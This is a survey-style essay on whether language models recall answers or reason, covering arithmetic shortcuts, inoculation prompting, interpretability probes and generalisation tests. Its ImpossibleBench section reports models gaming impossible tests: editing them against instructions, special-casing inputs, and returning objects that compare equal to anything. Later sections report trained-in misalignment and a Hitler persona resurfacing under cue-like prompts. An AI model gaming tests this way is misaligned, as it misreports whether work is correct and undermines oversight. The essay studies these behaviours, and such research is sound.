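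Wang and colleagues added a shortcut by using chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, in arithmetic that wraps around at 38. Some values of c make the answer easier to guess. For example, multiplying by 0 always gives 0, and multiplying by 19 gives only 0 or 19. The researchers replaced d with a random number and measured how much the model's prediction changed. When c was 0, 2 or 19, the prediction changed less than it did on the full set of problems, and the model was more likely to reach the right answer after writing a wrong step. They conclude that shortcut features encourage models to skip steps.

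Much of this difference would appear even in a model that never skipped a step. When c is 0, the correct answer is 0 whatever d is. A model that always used the written step would therefore give the same answer after a random replacement on about 52% of the shortcut problems and about 4% of the others. This makes the result weak evidence that cues like the professor's opinion make models ignore their reasoning. The experiment with corrupted steps is more convincing, although its three-layer models are very different from any system that people use.

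### Tests that no correct program can pass

Coding agents often receive a stronger cue than a professor's opinion, because they can read the tests used to grade their work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this access to measure cue-based shortcuts without interpreting the model's reasoning. It changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A correct program fails such a test, so any program that passes must violate the specification.

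In the one-off version, the researchers changed the expected result of a single test. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the same function had to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The conflicting version gives clearer evidence because no ordinary function can satisfy both tests, whereas a model that follows a single odd test may have misread the specification.

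To pass the tests, some models edited them, although the prompt told them not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case, counted calls to the function and changed the result on the second one, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

Zhong and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini), three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. These were 2025 models, and none was a leading system in late 2026, so the rates are not a guide to current models. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on real software repositories, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems.

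Wording had a large effect on the short problems. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification "and pass all tests". A second prompt left out those words. GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the impossible tasks under both prompts. A stricter prompt told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. The table shows the share of conflicting tasks that models passed under looser and strict wording.

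| | Looser wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | more than 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software repositories | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repositories | 55% | 50% |

There were 103 short problems and 349 repository tasks. The change for Claude Opus 4.1 is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three changes are not.

The 92% is partly due to conflicting instructions. A model told to follow the specification and pass all the tests has to disobey one of these instructions, and passing the tests at least produces a visible success. But removing the instruction to pass the tests did not help much, perhaps because the models treated the presence of tests as an instruction to pass them. The strict prompt gave the models another option.

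A similar change helped on the repository tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let the models stop and flag a problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing in all the models tested this way, but also made them worse at ordinary tasks.

The strict prompt seems to have made the models more selective, not just more cautious. Zhong and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between their four prompt wordings on the original, solvable short problems. If the strict prompt had only made the models reluctant to finish, their scores on those problems should have fallen too. By contrast, the prompts that encouraged arithmetic shortcuts mostly increased shortcut use on suitable and unsuitable problems alike. One difference is that the strict coding prompt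 describes how to recognise the problem cases, while "use easy calculations" does not.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

A prompt can reduce a model's use of a shortcut only while the prompt is present. Inoculation prompting instead tries to prevent the model from learning to use the shortcut by default, by explicitly requesting the shortcut in prompts during training.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on a collection of programs, but many of them pass their tests by hard-coding the answers. For example, one problem is to find the largest number in a list, the visible test uses the list 3, 9, 4, and the program returns 9. Training on this example could teach the model useful skills, such as writing a function in the right format, but could also teach it to hard-code answers. With inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the problem, such as "Your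 code should only work on the provided test case", and trains the model on the altered problem with the original program. If the method works, when users later give the model problems without the instruction, it keeps the useful skills but hard-codes less than it would have after ordinary training.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, explain this with a simple model. Training pushes the model towards the rate of cheating in its examples. If the instruction already produces cheating at nearly that rate, there is little left to learn. In symbols, with k for how well the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts:

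change without the instruction = k × (rate in the examples − rate the instruction already produces)

For example, suppose that every training example contains cheating, and that the original model cheats 5% of the time on ordinary prompts. If the instruction already makes the model cheat 80% of the time and k is 1, training adds 20 points to the rate on ordinary prompts, bringing it to 25%. An irrelevant instruction that leaves the model cheating 5% of the time gives no protection, so the final rate on ordinary prompts is 100%. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for traits such as playfulness and brevity in GPT-4.1 mini, and found values close to 1.

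A toy experiment in another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), shows how selective the method can be. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on maths solutions written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always respond in Spanish", the model later answered in capitalised English 35% of the time, although none of the training solutions were in English. Adding "Be concise" to the later prompt raised this to 75%. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish at least 96% of the time, with or without "Be concise".

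### Results for shortcuts

Wichers and colleagues tested the hard-coding case with Qwen2-7B, using one visible test and two hidden ones for each problem. Every program in the main training set used the hard-coding shortcut. Even so, with two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model produced more correct solutions than it had before training. All four worked better than training normally and then asking for a general solution at test time. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the language C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

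Their explanation fits this result poorly. None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, so under the formula they should not have protected it. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model didn't follow the instructions because it had not yet learned to follow any. It may have learned to follow them during training, which the formula doesn't account for. In four other cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training did tend to protect better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90.

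In another experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0 to 2, so the model could use ambiance as a shortcut. The researchers then tested it on reviews with the pattern reversed, where relying on that cue lowered its accuracy. Adding a sentence to the training prompts saying that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy in the best case. Naming the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, recovered much less.

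The method also reduced the tendency to accept a suggested answer. Gemma 2B was trained on examples in which the user's proposed solution to a maths problem was always correct, which taught it to agree with wrong solutions too. Telling it during training to "behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective, for no obvious reason.

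Tan and colleagues studied a broader side effect by training GPT-4.1 to exploit flawed scoring in harmless tasks, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompts. When later prompted without the instruction, the model was much less likely to hard-code answers to new programming problems than a model trained normally, but it still exploited the scoring in tasks like those it had trained on. They suggest this happened because the instruction described general malice rather than the particular habit. If so, the choice of instruction determines which behaviour training suppresses.

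None of these models was a leading system of late 2026. Both papers used only supervised training, in which the model imitates examples. This training clearly changed the models' default behaviour, whereas the fine-tuning for number sense barely changed how often models used arithmetic shortcuts without being asked.

### Does the behaviour come back?

Inoculation could make a model more likely to take the shortcut when someone asks for it. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, hard-coded more often when asked than the same model trained without inoculation, and it also complied more with other harmful requests.

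More awkwardly, the behaviour might return when nobody asks for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on GPT-4.1, measuring hostile, dishonest or dangerous answers to general questions rather than coding shortcuts. In one experiment, the model learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. Under the same instruction, it later gave harmful answers to about 22% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if it had written them itself. When trained on its own answers, it gave no harmful answers under a similar harmless instruction or an opposite one.

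Other training examples produced wider leaks. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. The training instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All the persona questions asked for answers in an unusual format, and so did the tests. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies. With inoculation, nine of the ten copies almost never did so when the test had no further instruction. Adding the training instruction brought the rate close to 100%. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90% across copies, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies.

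The inoculated copies also gave harmful answers to 6% of general questions with no added instruction, compared with 11% for copies trained normally. So some of the behaviour had spread to prompts that resembled the training instruction only in format.

The choice of training instruction mattered again. When Dubiński and colleagues used one about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only very similar wording brought the persona back. This fits the earlier finding from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that prompts revive a behaviour when they put the model into a state similar to its state during training. But two instructions are too few to show which kind of wording is safest.

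Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, so these results matter beyond toy experiments. That training rewards the model's own attempts and includes its written reasoning. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, both features usually reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

### What a low rate under neutral prompts shows

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. If a model gives no bad answers in 800 independent attempts, its true failure rate on such prompts is probably below about 0.4%. The result provides almost no information about the failure rate on prompts that resemble the training examples.

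Dubiński and colleagues found a wide gap of this kind without any inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave harmful answers to general questions less than 2.1% of the time, but 31.2% of the time when the prompt asked it to write the answer inside Python code. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from less than 0.4% to 22.3%. The format request would look harmless to most users, and a model without this training would not give such answers to the same prompt.

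Suppose that one request in 1,000 resembles the training examples, and that the model misbehaves on 20% of those and on no others, for an overall rate of 0.02%. A test of 800 randomly chosen requests would show no misbehaviour about 85% of the time, but a service that handles a million requests a day would see about 200 cases daily. A low rate on neutral requests is still useful, because most requests are neutral, but it can't show whether training removed the behaviour or only tied it to a cue.

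A better test would use the training instruction, a paraphrase of it, its opposite and harmless prompts in the same format. For the hard-coding model, one prompt could be a request for a program that passes a wide range of tests, which shares several words with the training instruction but has the opposite meaning. The test should also run the same prompts on the original model and on one trained without inoculation. Any model that follows instructions will hard-code some answers when told to, so the comparison is needed to measure how much of the behaviour comes from training.

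## What inside the model decides between recall and working the problem out?

Researchers can study a model's internal activity for evidence that its outputs don't provide. They have traced parts of the mechanism for arithmetic and found signals that distinguish different kinds of question. It is less clear whether any of these signals determines how a model solves a particular problem.

A language model processes text as tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer updates. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

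One tool, called a probe, is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, such as 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. Researchers choose the weights, which define a direction, so that the sum is high for one kind of prompt and low for another. They then test the probe on new prompts. If it works, the state contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might recover a prompt's length even if length has no effect on the answer.

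The other tool, activation patching, tests whether a component of the model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and copy the component's activity from the second run into the first. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component affects the answer. In a simpler version, researchers switch a component off or hold it at its average value.

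### Sums from many narrow patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both tools to study how models answer short sums without writing any steps. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. Patching showed that a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, a probe at that position could recover the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers (1.5% of the total) were enough to produce correct answers.

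Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. In the case of 226 − 68, one neuron is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or two equal numbers. This simplified example shows how three such patterns could single out the answer:

| Pattern in the result | 157 | 158 | 168 |
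|---|---|---|---|
| Lies between 150 and 180 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ends in 8 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The real model combines many more neurons, which overlap and contribute unequally. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern the researchers had defined.

Nikankin and colleagues switched neurons off to test whether the model relies on them. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other sums. The model still got many of these sums right, partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the correct answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off the neurons for several patterns that fit the same sum. Sums that the model got wrong had more matching neurons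 than sums it got right, but those neurons together supported the correct answer slightly less.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise individual sums nor follow a general algorithm. What the neurons do lies somewhere between the two. This mechanism could also explain why the small model studied by Bolton and colleagues is often wrong by only about 1% when it multiplies immediately. The patterns for a rough range could work while those for exact digits fail. But the Nikankin study doesn't explain why a model asked for 98 × 14 writes out a long multiplication instead of 1,400 − 28, because its prompts left no room for written working.

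Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a competing account of the same kind of calculation in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as turning a ten-place dial 9 places forward from 6 ends at 5. Their experiments give causal evidence that addition and subtraction depend on the helix. The two accounts may overlap, because rotations could supply the remainders that some of the neurons described by Nikankin and colleagues respond to.

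### A model's account of its own addition

In a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model since superseded, adds 36 and 59. The researchers followed features, which are patterns of internal activity with a recognisable meaning. One path through these features combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. Another path used the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

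The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The last-digit path resembles the first part of this method, but the researchers found no sign of the carrying step. They suggest the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer it gave immediately.

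Asking a model which strategy it used is most misleading when the model gave its answer before showing any working. If it writes 98 × 14 = 1,400 − 28 before it answers, the text at least records the method it set out, and its later steps can depend on that line. The text still doesn't show how the model subtracted 28 from 1,400. The judges in the arithmetic experiments classified these written methods, so their results don't depend on whether the model can describe its internal calculations.

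The same last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In one case, the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature helped determine the answer.

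The model still has to use a reusable component at the right time. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards 9, but other features indicate that another step follows, and the model answers 27. The researchers traced much of this calculation but did not determine how the model recognises that a journal citation calls for addition, which is the internal counterpart of judging whether a method applies.

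### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. They gave models questions that require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that require facts, such as the capital of the USA. They recorded the internal state at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and calculated

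direction = average state for reasoning questions − average state for factual questions

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning and (1, 1) for facts. The direction would be their difference, (2, 0). Adding half of it to a state of (1, 1) gives (2, 1), which is halfway from the facts average to the reasoning average. Removing the direction from (1, 1) gives (0, 1).

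The researchers tested four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. In each, a single direction separated the two kinds of question across different subjects, formats and languages. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large benchmark required, and its ratings correlated with the questions' positions along the direction (rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Coding problems, which usually require both facts and reasoning, fell near the middle. In three of the four families, the pattern was much the same before and after the models learned to follow instructions, so it probably came from the original training text.

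These results are correlations, but Hong and colleagues also report that strengthening the direction while a model answered improved its performance on reasoning tasks. This is causal evidence that the direction affects performance, but weaker evidence that the models switched from recalling answers to working them out, since the change could also help a model that was already reasoning but doing it poorly.

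The direction separates questions by what they seem to require, which may differ from what the model does. Summing the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is an arithmetic problem, but a model may recall the answer, 5,050. It may also recall the answer to a riddle it has seen before instead of reasoning. Comparing original riddles with altered versions would test more directly whether the direction tracks recall. If it does, riddles that the model can complete word for word should lie nearer the factual side than unfamiliar riddles of the same kind.

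Better scores on reasoning questions also don't show whether the model became better at choosing when to calculate or only more inclined to calculate. To find out, researchers would need to test the same change on factual questions and on problems with a well-known correct answer.

### Is the missing constraint present inside the model?

When a model recommends walking to a car wash, it may have failed to infer that the car has to be there, or it may have represented this fact without using it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried to separate these explanations with four versions of each of 100 everyday questions. For the car wash, the four versions could be:

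- the original question, where the need for the car is unstated
- a question about buying a gift card there, which removes the constraint
- the original question plus a sentence saying that the car must be present
- the original question plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length

The last version checks whether extra text alone changes the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers from the two models that the researchers also examined internally:

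| Model | Unstated | Removed | Stated | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 76.5 | 94.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 69.4 |

Stating the constraint helped both models, while adding an irrelevant sentence lowered their scores. Both models could therefore use the constraint when it was in the prompt.

The researchers then trained probes to distinguish questions with an unstated constraint from those without one. The best probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. All versions of a scenario were kept in the same data split, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the scenario. But the probes already reached about 80% within the first few layers, so they may partly have detected typical differences in wording rather than an inference about what was feasible.

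Li and colleagues reasoned that if the models used this information, a stronger probe signal should go with a stronger preference for the correct answer. The rank correlations were only 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers interpret this as a routing problem, in which the constraint is present internally but has little influence on the decision.

That test may be flawed, because the researchers appear to have measured preference for the correct answer, which changes when the constraint is removed. A model that used the constraint perfectly would strongly prefer the correct answer in both versions, "drive" in one and "walk" in the other. If the calculation pooled the two versions, we would expect a weak correlation even from that model.

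Patching provides a better test. The researchers copied the final token's state from the version that stated the constraint into the run that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, the average log-probability gap between the correct and incorrect answers rose from 1.40 to 7.78, which changes the odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. The same replacement in questions without the constraint reduced the gap only from 1.66 to 0.82. If the patch had only carried over a preference for "drive", it should have harmed those questions much more. This is good causal evidence that the copied state helps Qwen3-14B apply the constraint selectively.

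In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure had almost no effect, changing the gap from 0.49 to 0.42. Li and colleagues conclude that the part of the model that decides does not use the constraint. Another explanation is that the model had not yet decided. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out reasoning before it answers, but the researchers measured its preference immediately after the prompt. On questions without the constraint, that preference was close to zero on average, even though the model's full responses were right 86.8% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they patched only one layer, so the constraint may take effect through other layers.

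The paper makes broader claims about 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Seven of them over-applied constraints, which Li and colleagues attribute to intact routing and a bias towards the cautious answer. But they did not examine the internals of any of the seven, so this explanation is a hypothesis based on outputs.

The new paper's claim that prompts can't fix the problem also needs checking. The paper reports that asking GPT-5.4 to list preconditions lowered its accuracy on questions without a constraint by about 45 points. The earlier car-wash study, on what appear to be the same scenarios, found a change of only 5 points. The new paper also lists an accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one test of extended reasoning, which is impossible. These problems don't affect the patching result for Qwen3-14B, but the figures for prompts and extended reasoning are unreliable until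 someone explains them.

### Default answers that follow search order

A model can keep giving the same answer without having memorised it. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models puzzles that have several correct solutions. The models came from the Qwen3, Olmo 3.1, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families and had 1.7 to 117 billion parameters. Each tended to return one solution far more often than random choice would, and different models often favoured the same one.

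Hou and Tang found that a simple search procedure often predicts which correct answer a model favours. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara must each work on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Ben can't work on Wednesday. A search in name order gives Ann Monday, Ben Tuesday and Cara Wednesday. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Ben Monday, then Ann Tuesday and Cara Wednesday. Both schedules are correct, but the models' answers usually resembled those from the second search. If the prompt lists the days in reverse, the second search gives Ben Tuesday, Ann Wednesday and Cara Monday.

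The researchers fixed their predictions before testing the models on new puzzles. Where the two procedures led to different solutions, the models' answers matched the search that starts with the fewest options 26 to 45 percentage points more often than they matched name order. Across all new puzzle presentations, the predicted solution was the most common valid answer 63 to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess. These matches are only correlational, but changing the order of the listed values also moved the answers to the newly predicted solution, which shows that the order in the prompt had a causal effect on the models' answers.

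Three models tested on abstract puzzles could also produce the solutions they rarely chose. When added facts left only one solution, the models gave it in 95 to 100% of attempts, however rare it had been before. Asking them to choose at random barely changed the variety of their answers, while shuffling the puzzle increased it substantially.

Some of the puzzles came from a public collection, so the models might have learned the published solutions. Hou and Tang removed clues until each puzzle had two to four solutions, including the published one. If the models were recalling the published solution, it should have appeared more often than the search procedures predicted. After shuffling, its rate exceeded the prediction by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in the three models with predictions, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This counts against strong recall of the published solutions, but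 nobody knows whether the models had seen them. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that models recall riddles, because a famous riddle probably appears in training text much more often than an ordinary grid puzzle.

In its original form, a trip-planning benchmark lists each pair of connected cities in the order they appear in the published itinerary. Three models returned that itinerary 10 to 12 points more often with this order than with a randomised one. Without the randomised version, researchers could have mistaken the effect of this cue for memorisation of the benchmark.

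Search order only partly explains the models' answers. When Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice to the answers, the procedures accounted for 52 to 80% of the mixture, depending on the model. The order that helped predict answers also varied by task. For calendars, five of the six models favoured the earliest available time, while Qwen3-1.7B tended to avoid it. Hou and Tang did not examine the models' internal activity, and they stress that their rule predicts answers but does not show how the models compute them. The search habit may be a memorised strategy, learned from many worked puzzles, even if the answers are not.

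The models' written reasoning partly indicates when they settle on an answer. Hou and Tang cut off reasoning at different points and had the model continue 16 times from each point. For puzzles with four or six solutions, continuations typically reached the original answer at least 90% of the time only after 40 to 80% of the reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. In all three models tested, the share of continuations that reached the original answer rose noticeably around the first trial assignment, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". These models often had not settled on an answer by the end of the prompt, so measuring their internal state at that point could miss part of the decision.

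### From small open models to current systems

Outsiders can patch only models whose internal activity they can access, so most of this evidence comes from small open models. Some results may hold regardless of size. Nikankin and colleagues found similar arithmetic patterns in Llama 3 70B, and Hou and Tang's search rule worked for models of very different sizes. Design details could matter as much as size. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes numbers one digit at a time might add differently, because it could use a method closer to column addition.

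None of these studies tested a leading system of late 2026. While reasoning, such a system could first recall a familiar answer, then take account of a changed detail and work out a different one. A developer with internal access could test this by patching the model at several points in its reasoning, using original and altered riddles. If restoring the altered detail early changed the final answer but restoring it later did not, the developer would know roughly when the remembered solution became fixed.

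## Do the strategies carry over to new problems?

An abstract rule should carry over to problems with new numbers, new symbols or greater length, as in these versions of one sum:

| Version | Problem | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | 68 + 57 = 125 | nothing |
| Near transfer | 86 + 47 = 133 | the numbers |
| Changed representation | er + vy = dav | the symbols (u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9) |
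| Extension | 6,868,686,868 + 5,757,575,757 = 12,626,262,625 | the length |

Column addition solves all the new versions. A model that had memorised only common sums would fail every one, while a model that had learned to add ordinary digits up to some length might solve only those with new numbers. Most of the experiments test ordinary procedures like column addition, not efficient shortcuts such as treating 98 as 100 − 2. They are therefore better evidence of whether models can carry over a method at all than of whether they carry over a shortcut.

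### Can examples settle which rule a model has learned?

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that no list of correct answers can show which rule produced them. They take the argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called "quus":

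x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

The person is now asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. The earlier sums don't show whether they were following addition or quus, a rule that matches addition on those sums but gives 5 for this one. Infinitely many different rules fit any finite list of sums.

One reply is that the person was already disposed to answer 125. But a sceptic can ask what shows that the person's disposition would still match addition for even larger numbers. Kripke's own answer was that other people hold a speaker to a rule by correcting mistakes. Barman and colleagues object that a model's test answers are only compared with a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. They add that knowing which answers count as correct doesn't show what ability produced them.

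The argument applies equally to people and to the researchers' own tests, so it can't show that models in particular lack rules. It is more useful as a guide to designing tests. A correct answer to 68 + 57 rules out this version of quus but not one that starts to differ from addition at 1,000, so a good test includes problems at the points where a likely substitute would start to fail.

A small model's strategy can stop working just past the lengths it was trained on. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to add numbers of up to 20 digits. It got 76% of those sums right, but none with 21 or 22 digits. When they gave the model labels for the digit columns, it got 73% of the 21- and 22-digit sums right and 34% of those with 23 or 24 digits. The labels don't explain how to add or carry, so trouble lining up the digits probably caused much of the original failure.

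### From one word problem to another

Barman and colleagues also wrote 214 pairs of problems based on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions. In one original problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. In the paired problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration and sells the rest for 17 dollars each, so it earns (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485 dollars.

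The models first solved the laboratory problem directly. In a separate test, the prompt assigned a letter to each quantity in the egg problem, and the models wrote a formula for it, such as (a − b − c) × d. They then had to apply their own formula to the laboratory problem.

Testing only direct solving would have made Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B look almost equally good. They solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems directly, a difference of three problems. When they used their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%, a difference of 32.

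The smaller model solved nine in ten of the problems without a formula, so it may still have had a general method despite its lower score. It was less reliable at stating a method in symbols and then following it. Similarly, people can work out a bill correctly but have trouble writing the algebra.

With larger numbers, the models often wrote a correct formula but got the wrong answer. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the original problems and then solved 181 of their partners. When the largest number in each new problem had 13 digits, it solved only 90 of the 191, although its formulas were still correct. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3% across all the pairs, even though more than 85% of its formulas were right. With numbers this large, the formula may not have helped at all, since Qwen3-32B scored 45.3% when given the labelled quantities without a formula and 43.5% with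 one.

### A correct sum without the supplied rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put a rule for column addition in the prompt: add the last digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, remove the digits just used, and repeat. The models had to record their progress after every step before giving the sum.

Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct record. The true number may be lower, because no records passed a more lenient check described in an appendix to the paper.

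For 55,900 + 40,560, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 for every digit of the result. Its final record would have given 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. It can't have read that answer off its record, and may have used something like the narrow numerical patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Across all lengths, the answer matched the record in only 28 of the 594 sums the model got right. The model wrote the right carry in 49.4% of steps, about as often as it would have by always writing the same carry.

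The rule still helped this model with long numbers. At 35 digits, it got 39% of sums right with the rule, 26% when asked for the sum alone and 14% with chain-of-thought prompting. Copying out the remaining digits at each step may have helped it keep its place, even though its carries were wrong. The other models almost always did worse with the rule than with the better of the other two prompts.

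Models can follow a supplied rule more faithfully in other tasks. In 500 geometry questions, the prompt gave a rule, such as one for deciding whether three points lie on a line, and the models showed their working before answering yes or no. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-32B was right 62.0% of the time, and its working was sound in 61.6% of cases. OLMo-2-32B was right almost as often (57.4%), but its working was sound in only 17.6% of cases.

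All ten models in these experiments were open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading system of late 2026. The researchers switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning.

### Sums written in letters

New symbols caused much larger losses than new numbers for Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* They tested sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, then replaced the digits with letters, as in er + vy. The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to carry and gave two worked examples, so the models had nothing to discover. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models:

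| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2 | 27.2 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise the fall from 99.8% to 7.5% and conclude that models add by matching patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result doesn't fit that summary well. The last two rows suggest that extended reasoning helps, because the DeepSeek model is the Llama model trained further to imitate long written reasoning. But Gemini 2.0 Flash improved only from 9.3% to 10.8% with its reasoning mode. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

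The researchers also checked whether models got A + B right but B + A wrong. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%. They treat this as a failure to grasp that order doesn't matter, but random mistakes could produce a similar rate. The model got 83% of sums right overall, so if its errors were independent, it would get the first order right and the second wrong in about 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of pairs, even if it knew the rule.

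### Unfamiliar alphabets

Children cope better than some models with new symbols. In Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, the puzzles ask, for example, what gh should change to if ab changes to ac. The usual answer is gi. The Greek version changes αβ to αγ and asks about ζη, and a third version uses an invented list of keyboard symbols. The participants were 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four models, each of which took the test about as many times as there were adults. They gave the usual answer in these percentages of cases:

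| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

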